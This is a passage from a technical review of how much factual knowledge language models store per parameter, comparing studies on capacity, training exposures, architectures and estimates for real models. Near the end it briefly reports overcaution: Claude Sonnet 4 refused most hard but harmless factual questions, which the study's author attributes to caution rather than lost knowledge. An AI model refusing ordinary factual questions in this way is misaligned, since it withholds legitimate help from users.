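*Cram Less to Fit More* proposes using the training loss to find facts that it describes as taking up space without being learnable, then dropping them and evening out how often the others appear. On artificial data, this raised accuracy to the capacity limit. On Wikipedia text, a model with 110 million parameters learned 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as it did with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on all the data. The larger model therefore had roughly ten times the parameters but learned only about 1.3 times as many facts as the smaller one did with standard training. It was probably using most of its capacity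 for other things, or hadn't seen the remaining facts often enough.

Evening out the frequencies is compatible with the finding by Zucchet and colleagues that an uneven distribution can help. In their experiments, uneven data helps the model get through the plateau sooner, but even frequencies are best after that.

Facts compete for space with each other as well as with web text. In the BERT experiment from 2020, the training data contained regular facts, which followed a pattern across a group, and exceptions to that pattern. The model learned all of the regular facts and about 80% of the exceptions. When each exception appeared ten times instead of once, the model learned every exception, but its accuracy on the regular facts fell to about 90%.

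Even two versions of the same fact can take up separate capacity. Lu and colleagues trained models to predict a company's legal representative from its name and, in the other direction, the company from the representative. Learning both directions for the same companies was about as hard as learning one direction for some companies and the other direction for different ones. The same was true of the difference in longitude between two companies, which the model could have calculated from the longitudes it had learned. Neither the reversed fact nor the difference adds any information, but each takes up capacity as though it did. A capacity ratio that counts the information once would therefore be lower on such data. Only closely related attributes of the same company, such as its type and the code for its type, took less space together than separately.

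Simple regularities save space in adapters. In *Specification Oracles*, Cull and McCarthy (2026) trained adapters on 596 facts about invented worlds with rooms, doors and factions. In some worlds the facts followed rules, such as all rooms in a region having the same hazard, while in others the values were independent. Accuracy was 18.5 percentage points higher in the worlds with rules, averaged over adapters of different sizes. The gain was smallest where several rules interacted. The main experiment had only three random versions of each type of world.

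The order of training also affects how much a model stores. Lu and colleagues found that when a model learns two types of facts in sequence, the second type overwrites much of what it stored about the first. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly damaged its memory of the old ones, and they traced the damage to the MLP layers. Rare facts are especially hard to retain because the model learns them slowly, and training on other text can erase them before they appear again.

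### MLP layers, gates and attention

Allen-Zhu and Li compared GPT-2 with two newer architectures, LLaMA and Mistral, which differ from it in their tokenizers, activation functions, the size or form of their MLP layers and several other details. After 1,000 exposures, these differences had little effect, and all three architectures stored about 2 bits per parameter. LLaMA models with fewer than 10 million parameters fell slightly behind, but caught up when they used the same vectors for input and output tokens, as GPT-2 does.

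GPT-2 models with much smaller MLP layers, or with none, also stored close to 2 bits per parameter. This is surprising because researchers usually think transformers store facts in their MLP layers. It shows that attention weights can store facts too, at least in a model without MLP layers. Such a model still stores far fewer facts in total, because it has far fewer parameters. A standard GPT-2 layer has about twice as many parameters in its MLP part as in its attention part. The experiment doesn't show how an ordinary model divides its facts between the two parts.

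With 100 exposures to each fact, capacity differs between architectures. GPT-2 stores about 1.3 times as much per parameter as LLaMA and Mistral. Removing GPT-2's MLP layers reduces its capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, but shrinking them to a quarter of their size has almost no effect. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, a 1.3-fold difference in capacity can be the difference between 70% and 90% accuracy.

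To find out what was holding LLaMA back, they changed it into GPT-2 one step at a time. In larger models, a single change made a noticeable difference, which was to replace the gated MLP with a standard one. A gated layer has one matrix more than a standard one, W_gate. It multiplies that matrix's output, number by number, with the usual output of the neurons:

W_out · (σ(W_in · x) × (W_gate · x))

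Neither the activation function nor the trainable biases in the normalization layers had a noticeable effect. Very small models benefited from GPT-2's tokenizer, which can treat a year such as 1991 as one token, while LLaMA's splits it into four digits. Allen-Zhu and Li tried three learning rates for the gated MLP and reported the best result, but used only one for the standard MLP, which gave the gated version an advantage in the comparison.

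They attribute the difference to training. Gated layers are less stable and need more time. This also explains why the gap closes after 1,000 exposures. A short run measures how fast an architecture learns, while a long one measures how much it can hold, and these architectures seem to differ in speed much more than in capacity. Something similar may apply to depth, since the slight disadvantage of single-layer models is larger after 100 exposures than after 1,000. (Basareh and colleagues, who count facts in another way, do find that depth matters in fully trained models.)

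Learning speed may matter most for rare facts in real models. If a fact appears about 100 times in the training text, a standard MLP should have the advantage, however well a gated MLP would do with more exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this only on biographies, in models that are tiny by current standards, so how much of the gap remains in a large model trained on mixed text is unknown.

Adapters provide an independent check on speed and capacity, because one can attach an adapter of the same size to different parts of a model. Tan and colleagues attached theirs to a small model with 2.2 million parameters and trained them on sequences of random tokens, which contain 704 bits each and no facts or grammar. The numbers therefore aren't directly comparable with the 2 bits of factual information. Here they are in bits per trained parameter:

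| What was trained | Parameters | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| Adapter on MLP layers | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on attention | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |

The MLP adapter starts out storing 1.9 times as much per parameter as the attention adapter. After sixteen times as much training, the factor falls to 1.5, and the attention adapter is still improving faster. This trend agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li, but the gap is far from closed. One possible reason is that an adapter has to work through a frozen model, whereas a model trained without MLP layers from the start can adjust all its other weights to compensate. Tan and colleagues note that an MLP adapter changes the vector at the current position directly, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions.

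On a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the MLP adapter stored more than four times as much per parameter as the attention adapter. Some of this gap may come from the training settings, because the attention adapter stored nothing at a higher learning rate.

Another experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that the effect of small output scores can be mistaken for a lack of capacity. An adapter attached to a model whose frozen weights were random stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on a model trained on Wikipedia text. The random model's output scores were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%, whatever the adapter did. When training could also adjust a single number that scales all the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the trained one, so it did not need a trained model's features to store facts.

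### Experts and rounding

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only one or a few of them. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only some of them for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version with 32 experts per layer. If d is the length of the vectors in the residual stream, each layer has 64d² parameters in its experts and 4d² in its attention part. With one expert per token, the layer uses 2d² + 4d² of its 68d² parameters, or 8.8%.

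A mixture-of-experts model that uses about one-eleventh of its parameters for each token stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than an ordinary model after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times less after 100. After 1,000 exposures, it stored nearly nine times as much as it would if capacity depended only on the parameters used for each token. Mixture-of-experts models often do worse than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters, and Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a lack of room for facts is probably not the reason.

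They also tested how precisely a model has to store its parameters. They trained the models with 16-bit numbers, then rounded the weights with a standard tool, which is called quantization. Rounding to 8 bits had a negligible effect on capacity, even in models that were full. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so the finer differences between weights can't have contained much factual information.

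Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity much more, to 0.7 bits per parameter in the conference version of Allen-Zhu and Li, a loss of almost two thirds. A model with half as many parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take the same memory and hold about 1.4 times as much, at 2 bits of facts per parameter. But the 0.7 figure is for one rounding method, applied after training. Four bits of memory can in principle hold 2 bits of facts, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that models may need to train with the rounding in place to reach that capacity.

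## Why other measurements give different numbers

Published figures for small transformers range from about 0.8 to about 152 bits per parameter. Most of the spread comes from differences in what the model has to store, how researchers train it, and which parameters they count. The gap between Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits and a figure of 3.6 for random strings is harder to explain.

### Random strings

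In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contains 11 bits and each string contains 704. Their models had 100,000 to 20 million parameters and stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. The paper's 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same figure.

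Morris and colleagues used random strings because ordinary text makes memorization hard to measure. A model can predict a sentence well without having stored it. One of their examples is a training text containing a request for 2¹⁰⁰ and the 31-digit answer, which a model might calculate rather than recall. They therefore split a model's information about its training data into two parts. Generalization is information about the process that produced the data, such as the rules of arithmetic or English grammar. Unintended memorization is the additional information about the particular data set.

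To measure the second part, they compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands for the general knowledge. The number of bits a model needs for a text is its total loss on that text, so

unintended memorization = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

An encoder with access to both models uses whichever gives the text the higher probability. If the reference model encodes a sentence in 40 bits and the trained model encodes it in 10, the trained model has memorized 30 bits. If the reference model can do arithmetic and encodes the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ in only 2 bits, the trained model can't have more than 2 bits of unintended memorization, however well it predicts them. The rest of the trained model's information about the text is generalization.

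For English text, the result depends on the reference model. Morris and colleagues used either a model of the same size trained on all the available data or a stronger model. Random strings avoid this problem because they have no general patterns to learn. Encoding each string with the reference model always takes 704 bits, and if the trained model takes fewer, the difference is memorization.

Morris and colleagues then trained each model on larger and larger data sets. As long as the strings fit, the model memorizes all of them, and the total number of stored bits grows with the data. The total eventually stops growing at the model's capacity. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,700 strings. If it trained on a million strings, it should still hold about 25 million bits, or an average of 25 of the 704 bits in each string. Capacity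 averaged 3.5 bits per parameter over 16 models of different shapes and ranged from 2.9 to 3.9.

The measured total falls below the plateau for the largest data sets. One model stored about 3.6 million bits from data sets of very different sizes, but only 2.95 million from a set of 4 million strings and 1.98 million from a set of 8 million. Every run had a million steps of 2,048 strings each, so each string in the set of 8 million appeared only about 256 times. Morris and colleagues expect that longer training would have brought these totals up to the plateau. When a data set is roughly just large enough to fill the model, each string appears far more often. For the 6.9-million-parameter model, each of 35,700 strings would have appeared about 57,000 times.

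On real text, unintended memorization also rises until the model reaches capacity. It then falls with more text, because the model replaces details of individual passages with patterns that help predict many passages. The details that remain tend to be unusual. For example, one model trained mostly on English could reproduce an entire Japanese passage from its first token.

Morris and colleagues count every parameter, including the embedding table, which accounts for about 65,500 of the 80,400 parameters in their smallest model. They also increased the vocabulary from 128 to 4,096 tokens while keeping the rest of the model the same. This raised the table's share of the parameters from 4% to 56%, but the amount stored only fell from about 3.5 bits per parameter to 3.4. The parameters in the table therefore seem to add about as much capacity as the others.

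### Random labels

The lowest figure comes from a study of grokking, in which a model fits its training examples long before it gets new ones right. In *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how much two-layer models with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters could memorize. They trained the models on examples made up of four random tokens and one random label, and counted only the information in the labels. There were 115 possible labels, so each label held about 6.8 bits. They plotted the most bits each model stored against its number of parameters and found a slope of 0.78 bits per parameter, or 0.83 when they forced the line through zero.

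Song and Ye trained these models with dropout and strong weight decay, which keeps pulling all the weights towards zero. Both make it harder for a model to memorize. An earlier version of the paper reported 2.16 bits per parameter with the same architecture, kind of data and weight decay, but without dropout. Dropout therefore probably accounts for most of the difference between 0.8 and 2. Song and Ye also caution that their figure is what the models achieved in these runs, not an upper limit for the architecture.

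They also measured how long a model takes to memorize random labels. If f is the size of the data set as a fraction of the model's capacity, their fitted curve is

epochs = 12.1 · exp(11.1 · f)

A data set that fills a quarter of the capacity takes about 190 epochs, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout switched on, which lengthened these times. But the steep rise helps explain why the training budget matters so much in capacity measurements, which by definition use nearly full models.

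### Random triples in a single layer

Basareh and colleagues measure how wide a transformer has to be to recall every fact in a data set. The width is the length of the vectors in the residual stream. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object. They use three relations, and for every subject and relation, they pick the object at random from all the entities. The data sets range from 15 entities and 45 facts to 16,640 entities and 49,920 facts. Each entity and each relation is a single token, so the model reads two tokens and has to produce a third, and it doesn't need to learn any sentences.

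Basareh and colleagues use a GPT-2 model with one layer and one attention head for their main experiment. A training run succeeds if the model gets every fact right for 50 steps in a row. Each step uses the whole data set, and a run can last 40,000 steps after a short warm-up, so the model sees each fact up to 40,000 times. They start at a width of 32, halve it until training fails, then narrow the range to find the smallest width that works. They repeat this for each data set with 120 combinations of training settings and three random seeds per combination, using the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings.

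The smallest sufficient width rose from 3.3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920 facts (these are averages over the seeds). The best fit is

width = 2.756 · ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

where N is the number of facts. For large N, doubling the number of facts adds about 1.9 to the width. Put the other way round, the number of facts a model can recall grows exponentially with its width.

Basareh and colleagues use a lack-of-fit test to compare this curve with others. The test checks whether a curve misses the average widths by more than the differences between seeds can explain. They reject a curve if p is below 0.05.

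| Curve | p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm with offset | 0.67 | not rejected |
| Logarithm without offset | 0.0009 | rejected |
| Power law (1.38 · N^0.259) | 0.00003 | rejected |
| Straight line | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | rejected |

The evidence against a power law comes from the largest data sets. With only the sets of up to 6,240 facts, the test doesn't reject a power law (p = 0.23). Basareh and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, fixing the width and looking for the largest data set the model could learn. Again, only the logarithm with an offset passed, but by a smaller margin (p = 0.085).

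The number of facts a model could learn grew more slowly than its number of layers. At a width of 8, a model with one layer could learn 730 facts and a model with 16 layers could learn 4,850, or 6.6 times as many. The test rejects proportional growth but doesn't distinguish between a logarithm and a power law with an exponent of 0.65. The deeper models may also have had too little training time. Successful runs with one layer typically needed about half of the training budget, while those with more layers needed 77 to 91%.

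### 152 bits or 2.18

Exponential growth with width is consistent with the finding that capacity is proportional to the number of parameters once the embedding table is included.

Specifying one of 16,640 entities takes 14.02 bits, so the 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits. A one-layer model of width d has 12d² + 15d non-embedding parameters. At a width of 19 this comes to 4,617, or 152 bits of facts per parameter. But these parameters can't hold all the facts, because even at 32 bits each they take up only 148,000 bits.

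The rest has to be in the embedding table, whose rows training can adjust to hold facts about each entity. With 16,643 tokens and a width of 19, the table has about 316,000 parameters. Dividing 700,000 bits by all 321,000 parameters gives 2.18 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues report both counts:

| Facts | Smallest width | Embedding table's share of parameters | Bits per non-embedding parameter | Bits per parameter, counting all |
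|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The values in the fourth column keep growing, while those in the last column level off a little above 2. Basareh and colleagues also tested this, and only curves that level off passed.

The logarithm follows from a constant number of bits per parameter. In the largest data set, each entity is the subject of three facts, which together contain 42 bits. Its row in the embedding table has 19 numbers, so each number has to account for about 2.2 bits. The number of bits needed to specify one entity grows with the logarithm of the number of entities, so at a fixed 2.2 bits per number, the rows have to get longer at the same rate. Each new entity also adds a row, so the total number of parameters grows at least in proportion to the number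 of facts.

The same calculation explains much of why adding depth helps less than expected. The models of width 8 hold between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter at every depth from 1 to 16 when all parameters are counted. Each extra layer adds the same number of parameters, but larger data sets need more bits per fact, so each layer makes room for fewer additional facts than the one before.

Another experiment by Basareh and colleagues is a good check on this explanation. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but went from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. The embedding table shrank from 9,217 rows to 192, and the smallest sufficient width rose from 6 to 45, because the model needed more parameters elsewhere when the table was too small to hold the facts. The bits per non-embedding parameter fell from about 230 to 2.4, while the bits per parameter, counting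 all parameters, stayed between about 1.8 and 2.2.

OLMo-3, a newer architecture, needed smaller widths than GPT-2 for the same data. It learned 6,240 facts at a width of 6, where GPT-2 needed about 14. That is about 5.3 bits per parameter if OLMo-3 uses the same table for input and output, as the GPT-2 version did, or 2.7 if it uses two separate tables. So the figure of 2.18 can't be assumed to hold for all transformers, even on this kind of data.

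Basareh and colleagues also compare their results with a theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato, which states that a transformer can memorize N facts with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 49,920 facts, that would be 223 parameters. Each would have to hold more than 3,000 bits, so the theorem can't apply to models that store their parameters as ordinary 16-bit or 32-bit numbers.

### Whether earlier models trained for long enough

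Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found a linear relationship between facts and parameters because they trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. To test this, they repeated the width experiment but tuned only the learning rate and batch size. The smallest width that could store the facts then grew as a power of the number of facts, with an exponent between 0.73 and 0.77. Because the number of non-embedding parameters grows with the square of the width, storing twice as many facts took about 2.8 times as many of these parameters. The logarithmic relationship appeared only in the full search, which also tuned weight decay and how the learning rate falls during training.

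Random batches were another obstacle, because an unlucky batch occasionally set the model back and it took many more steps to recover. Such setbacks occurred in a model of width 95 training on 1,500 facts, though a width of 10 or 11 was enough for 1,560 facts when each step used the whole data set.

Better training also let the models exploit regularities. If a relation is symmetric, as "sibling of" is, half of the facts follow from the other half. With the full search, models needed a smaller width for symmetric relations than for random ones once there were at least 360 facts. The same was true when one relation combined two others, as "grandmother of" does. With the restricted search, neither regularity saved any space. Lu and colleagues found that a fact and its reverse take up as much capacity as two unrelated facts, which may partly reflect how they trained their models. The tasks differ,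 though, because their models had to write a company's full name rather than a single token.

The criticism of the training budget also applies most to Lu and colleagues. Basareh and colleagues point out that the linear relationship comes from measurements after 50 to 200 epochs, although Lu and colleagues' curve doesn't flatten until about 1,000. Longer training would therefore have raised the capacities, but the relationship could still have been linear. A line that Lu and colleagues fitted to models with up to 38 million non-embedding parameters also predicted the capacity of a model with 308 million.

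Short training is a weaker objection to the measurements by Morris and colleagues. Basareh and colleagues correctly object that with a fixed number of steps, a model sees each item less often as the data set grows. But even a model with 20 million parameters, the largest in the random-string experiments, would see each string about 20,000 times when trained on a data set just large enough to fill it.

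Basareh and colleagues used forty times as many exposures as Allen-Zhu and Li's 1,000 and tuned much more thoroughly, but their GPT-2 models reached a ratio of 2.18, within the range of 2 to 2.3 that Allen-Zhu and Li reported. If Allen-Zhu and Li's training had left a lot of capacity unused, the ratio should have been much higher. The comparison isn't exact, because Basareh and colleagues require perfect recall, while Allen-Zhu and Li give credit for partly learned facts. Still, it gives little support to Basareh and colleagues' suggestion that language models may hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates indicate.

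Their study also has limits, several of which they acknowledge. The largest one-layer model has about 321,000 parameters, nearly all in the embedding table, and only has to complete triples. Real language models have a fixed vocabulary and split most names into several tokens, so learning about a new person doesn't add a row to the table. Basareh and colleagues say they haven't tested whether the logarithmic relationship holds when the table has a fixed size, or for more than 49,920 facts.

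Lu and colleagues estimate that a model trained for 100 epochs would need about 1,000 billion non-embedding parameters to store the 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database. If the formula of Basareh and colleagues held that far, a single layer with a width of about 54 and about 36,000 non-embedding parameters would be enough. But that count excludes the embedding table, which, with three facts per entity, would have 5 billion rows and about 270 billion parameters.

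### The figures side by side

| Study | Data | Exposures | Parameters counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1,000 | All, except table rows for unused tokens | 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter |
| Lu and colleagues | Real facts from Wikidata | 100 | Non-embedding | About 0.015 facts per parameter |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | About 20,000 or more for a full model | All | About 3.6 bits per parameter |
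| Song and Ye | Random labels | Up to 5,000 | All | 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter with dropout, 2.16 without |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples | Up to 40,000 | Non-embedding | 152 bits per parameter |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples | Up to 40,000 | All | 2.18 bits per parameter |

The choice of parameters fully explains the difference between 152 and 2.18, and dropout probably explains most of the difference between 0.8 and 2.16. Lu and colleagues' result isn't directly comparable with the others, because they counted facts, and real facts don't have a known number of bits.

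That leaves the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues' figure is 1.8 times that of Allen-Zhu and Li, though they call it only "slightly larger". The embedding table can't be the reason, since both studies count it. Numerical precision can't be the reason either, because training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers only raised the average from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li's formula leaves out the sentence templates and lists of universities and employers that a model trained on biographies also has to store, but these are too small to explain the gap. A few hundred short sentences and a thousand or so names contain very roughly 100,000 bits, compared with 55 million bits of facts about a million people.

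More exposures may account for some of the gap. Allen-Zhu and Li trained on each fact 1,000 times, while Morris and colleagues had trained on each string about 20,000 times or more by the time their models were full. However, Basareh and colleagues' GPT-2 models stayed near 2.2 with up to 40,000 exposures.

The kind of data may matter more. The studies that found about 2 bits all required the model to give a particular answer, such as a person's employer or the object of a triple, when given a particular cue. Morris and colleagues had their models continue random strings, in which every token carries new information. This is only a pattern across a handful of studies, which also differ in model size, depth and training. Testing whether the data are responsible would require training the same model on triples and on random strings, with equally thorough tuning for both.

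## How close real language models come to their capacity

The laboratory figures come from models trained almost entirely on facts. Ordinary models train on web pages, books and code, and nobody knows how many bits of fact such text contains, so nobody can measure how many a real model has stored the way Allen-Zhu and Li did with facts about invented people. The evidence on whether real models are near capacity is therefore indirect.

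### Wikipedia and textbooks

Language models may have plenty of room for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li predict that a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, can store 14 billion bits of knowledge. They believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

Their estimate of that knowledge starts from a word count. English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in early 2024. For textbooks, they added up the catalogues of three large publishers, which list at most about 95,000 titles, and rounded up to 100,000 books of 160,000 words each. That makes 16 billion words, or 20.5 billion with Wikipedia. They believe, but do not show, that these words contain fewer than 14 billion bits, or less than 0.7 bits per word.

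The paper's biographies provide a rough check. Anya Briar Forger's has 54 words and, in a data set of a million people, about 55 bits of facts, or 1 bit per word. If Wikipedia and the textbooks were that dense and never repeated anything, they would contain about 20 billion bits, too many for a 7-billion-parameter model to hold. But textbooks overlap heavily and use many of their words to explain things, so a figure below 0.7 bits per word is believable. If the estimate is too low by a factor of two or three, the model would need 14 or 21 billion parameters, which is still not large.

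The assumption about training matters more, because storing the 14 billion bits requires about 1,000 exposures to every fact. Allen-Zhu and Li think that one pass through Wikipedia might expose a model to the capital of the United States that often, but the founding year of a village may appear there only once. Repeating all 20.5 billion words 1,000 times would take 20.5 trillion words of training. With fewer exposures, or with other text mixed in, the same model would hold much less. So the estimate shows how much would fit after ideal training, not how much a real model contains.

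Tests on real models suggest that the largest ones have stored most of Wikipedia's facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages. The researchers gave each model the roughly 100 words leading up to the answer, either leaving the last sentence for the model to complete or adding a question, and counted the fact as stored if the model got it right more than half the time. The preceding text may have helped somewhat, although the researchers tried to exclude answers that it gave away. OpenAI and Google don't disclose how many parameters these models have, so we can't tell what fraction of their capacity the facts take up.

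### Wikidata and rare facts

Lu and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They estimate that a model trained for 100 epochs would need about 1 trillion non-embedding parameters to store Wikidata's 15 billion triples. They conclude that models should look up facts in external sources rather than store them all.

This estimate also depends on extending a straight line from models with at most half a billion parameters to one about 2,000 times as large. It seems high when converted to bits. If every answer were one of 100 million equally likely entities, it would contain about 27 bits, and the 15 billion triples would contain about 400 billion bits. Storing them would take 200 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 400 billion at 1 bit. Many real answers contain fewer than 27 bits. Lu and colleagues' figure is higher partly because the training was short and their 95% threshold was strict.

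Still, a 7-billion-parameter model could not store all of Wikidata under any plausible correction, because its 14 billion bits amount to less than one bit per triple. The two estimates are compatible because Wikidata contains far more facts than anyone would expect to find in textbooks.

Most of these facts are also rare in ordinary text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how rarity and model size combine. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated system to check the titles, authors and other details. The broadest topics have millions of scholarly works and the narrowest fewer than 50. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, none of them a mixture of experts, they fitted

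quality = σ(α · log₁₀(P) + β · log₁₀(S) + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality, and between 74 and 94% within a single family of models. In a simpler straight-line fit, a Llama model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.22 higher, while ten times as many works on a topic raised the score by about 0.08.

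Because the formula adds the two terms, more of one can make up for less of the other. If a model invents references on an obscure topic, more parameters or more text on the topic might have helped, but we can't tell which from the failure alone. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the number of works is only a rough measure of exposure. A topic with more works also has more facts to store, and the models were free to list the references they knew best.

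### Estimating size from obscure facts

If recall of rare facts depends on a model's size, then what a model recalls might indicate how large it is. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026), Bojie Li, a different Li from Allen-Zhu's co-author, used this idea to try to estimate the size of closed models, whose developers don't publish parameter counts.

Li collected 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, with 200 in each. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones, because a model can't reliably write questions about facts it hasn't stored. Another 557 came from Wikidata, many of them about founding years. A further 345 asked for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. The other 97 were added mainly by hand.

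Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six landmark models, from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth landmark answers it correctly and the third doesn't. The seventh tier contains questions that all six got wrong. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, reasoning that their answers were probably ambiguous. This removes bad questions, but it also builds some of the relationship between accuracy and size into the test.

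In the current version of the paper, accuracy rises by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The line explains 91% of the variation among 93 open models, which range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li reads the line backwards:

log₁₀(parameters) = (accuracy − intercept) / slope

As a check, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% prediction interval spans a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. Estimates above a trillion parameters are less certain because few open models are that large.

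The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. Scores could be negative because wrong answers lost points. Small models guess wrongly more often, so the change raised their scores the most. This made the fitted line between model size and score too flat, so a slightly higher score at the top translated into a much larger size estimate. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else.

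After both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. The critics didn't claim this was the true size. Removing the floor also made the line fit the open models less well, so a good fit wasn't enough to decide which scoring rule to use. Li, replying as bojieli, listed estimates for GPT-5.5 between 1.9 and 10.4 trillion under different choices and wrote that "no single point estimate is honest". He also said that AI agents had helped him produce the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review.

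The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 questions and reports ranges. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. In his reply, Li had calculated 7.6 trillion without a penalty, so changing the scoring rule hasn't made the estimate stable. The method can roughly rank models by how much they recall, but it can't determine GPT-5.5's size.

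It is even weaker evidence of how full a model is. Li's argument begins with the minimum number of parameters needed to store a given set of facts. But at about 9 bits per answer, the 1,311 remaining questions contain only about 12,000 bits, which would fit in 6,000 parameters. The estimates of trillions of parameters come entirely from the comparison with open models. The line could look the same if all those models used only half, or a tenth, of their capacity for facts.

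One result that survived the critics' tests is more directly relevant to how full models are. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models recalled no more of Li's facts than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points per month, too small to distinguish from zero. Meanwhile, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points per month at a given size.

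Three years of improvements didn't raise the newer models' recall, which is some evidence that space is limited. If the older models had a lot of free space and lacked only good training, one might expect their successors to recall more. But developers may have devoted the extra training to code and mathematics, which would do little to help a model recall a museum's founding year. Li divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, skills and language, and suggests that storing skills more efficiently could free up room for facts. In that case, recall should have improved along with reasoning, unless developers filled the freed room with more skills or the models weren't short of room.

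### Full, undertrained or occupied

A model that can't correctly give a certain museum's opening date could be in any of three simplified states, though a real model may combine them.

- **Full:** facts already take up the space available, so storing the museum's opening year would push out other facts.
- **Undertrained on rare facts:** the model has room for the year but saw it too few times to store it. More exposures would add the year at no cost to anything else.
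- **Occupied by other things:** the model holds far fewer facts than it could, because grammar, code and other patterns take up much of its capacity. Storing many more facts would make it worse at something else.

An occupied model has no more free space than a full one, but it would hold few factual bits. The clearest example comes from experiments by Gu and colleagues, in which small models ignored biographies while learning from web text. No one knows how much of a large model is occupied in this way. Smith and colleagues note that recall in three of their four model families rose with size at a little over half the rate of a theoretical reference, which would fit models that use about half their parameters for other things. But the reference rests on assumed exponents that can't be checked separately with their data, so the result doesn't measure how the parameters are divided.

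Lower accuracy on rare facts also doesn't show whether a model is undertrained or full. Li found that for entities with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. For entities with at most five such pages, the figures were 30% and 26%. His explanation is that a famous bridge's name appears in every text about it and its opening year in only a few. Undertraining could explain this gap, since a year takes only about 9 bits to store, but a full model would show the same pattern, because it lowers its loss most by keeping the facts that come up often and leaving out the rest.

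If a larger model gives the right year, that is also only weak evidence that the original model was full. The larger model has more room, but Smith and colleagues' formula suggests that it also needs less exposure to learn a fact. If the original model learns the year after seeing it more often, that doesn't prove it had room to spare, because a full model could learn the year too by losing something else.

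A better test would train two copies of a model from scratch on the same text, except that one copy would also see a large set of rare facts many more times. Researchers would then compare everything else the copies can do. If the second copy learned the rare facts and lost nothing, the first had been undertrained. If the second copy lost other facts, that would suggest the first was already full. If it got worse at grammar or code, that would suggest those abilities had been using the space. The set would have to be large because one more fact takes up too little room to cause a noticeable loss. Fine-tuning a finished model on the new facts wouldn't work, since that can damage what it has already learned even when it has room.

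All of this assumes that the fact is missing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that the largest models had stored rare facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but often did more than 25 points worse on questions about the rare facts. A model may also decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on Li's questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Li suspects that most of the difference is due to caution rather than lost knowledge, though we can't tell from a refusal whether the model still stores the fact.

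## Many facts in one weight matrix

A capacity ratio does not show whether each fact has its own parameters or shares them with other facts. The simplest model of sharing is a single weight matrix, and two papers from 2026 calculate how many associations it can hold.

### Two kinds of superposition

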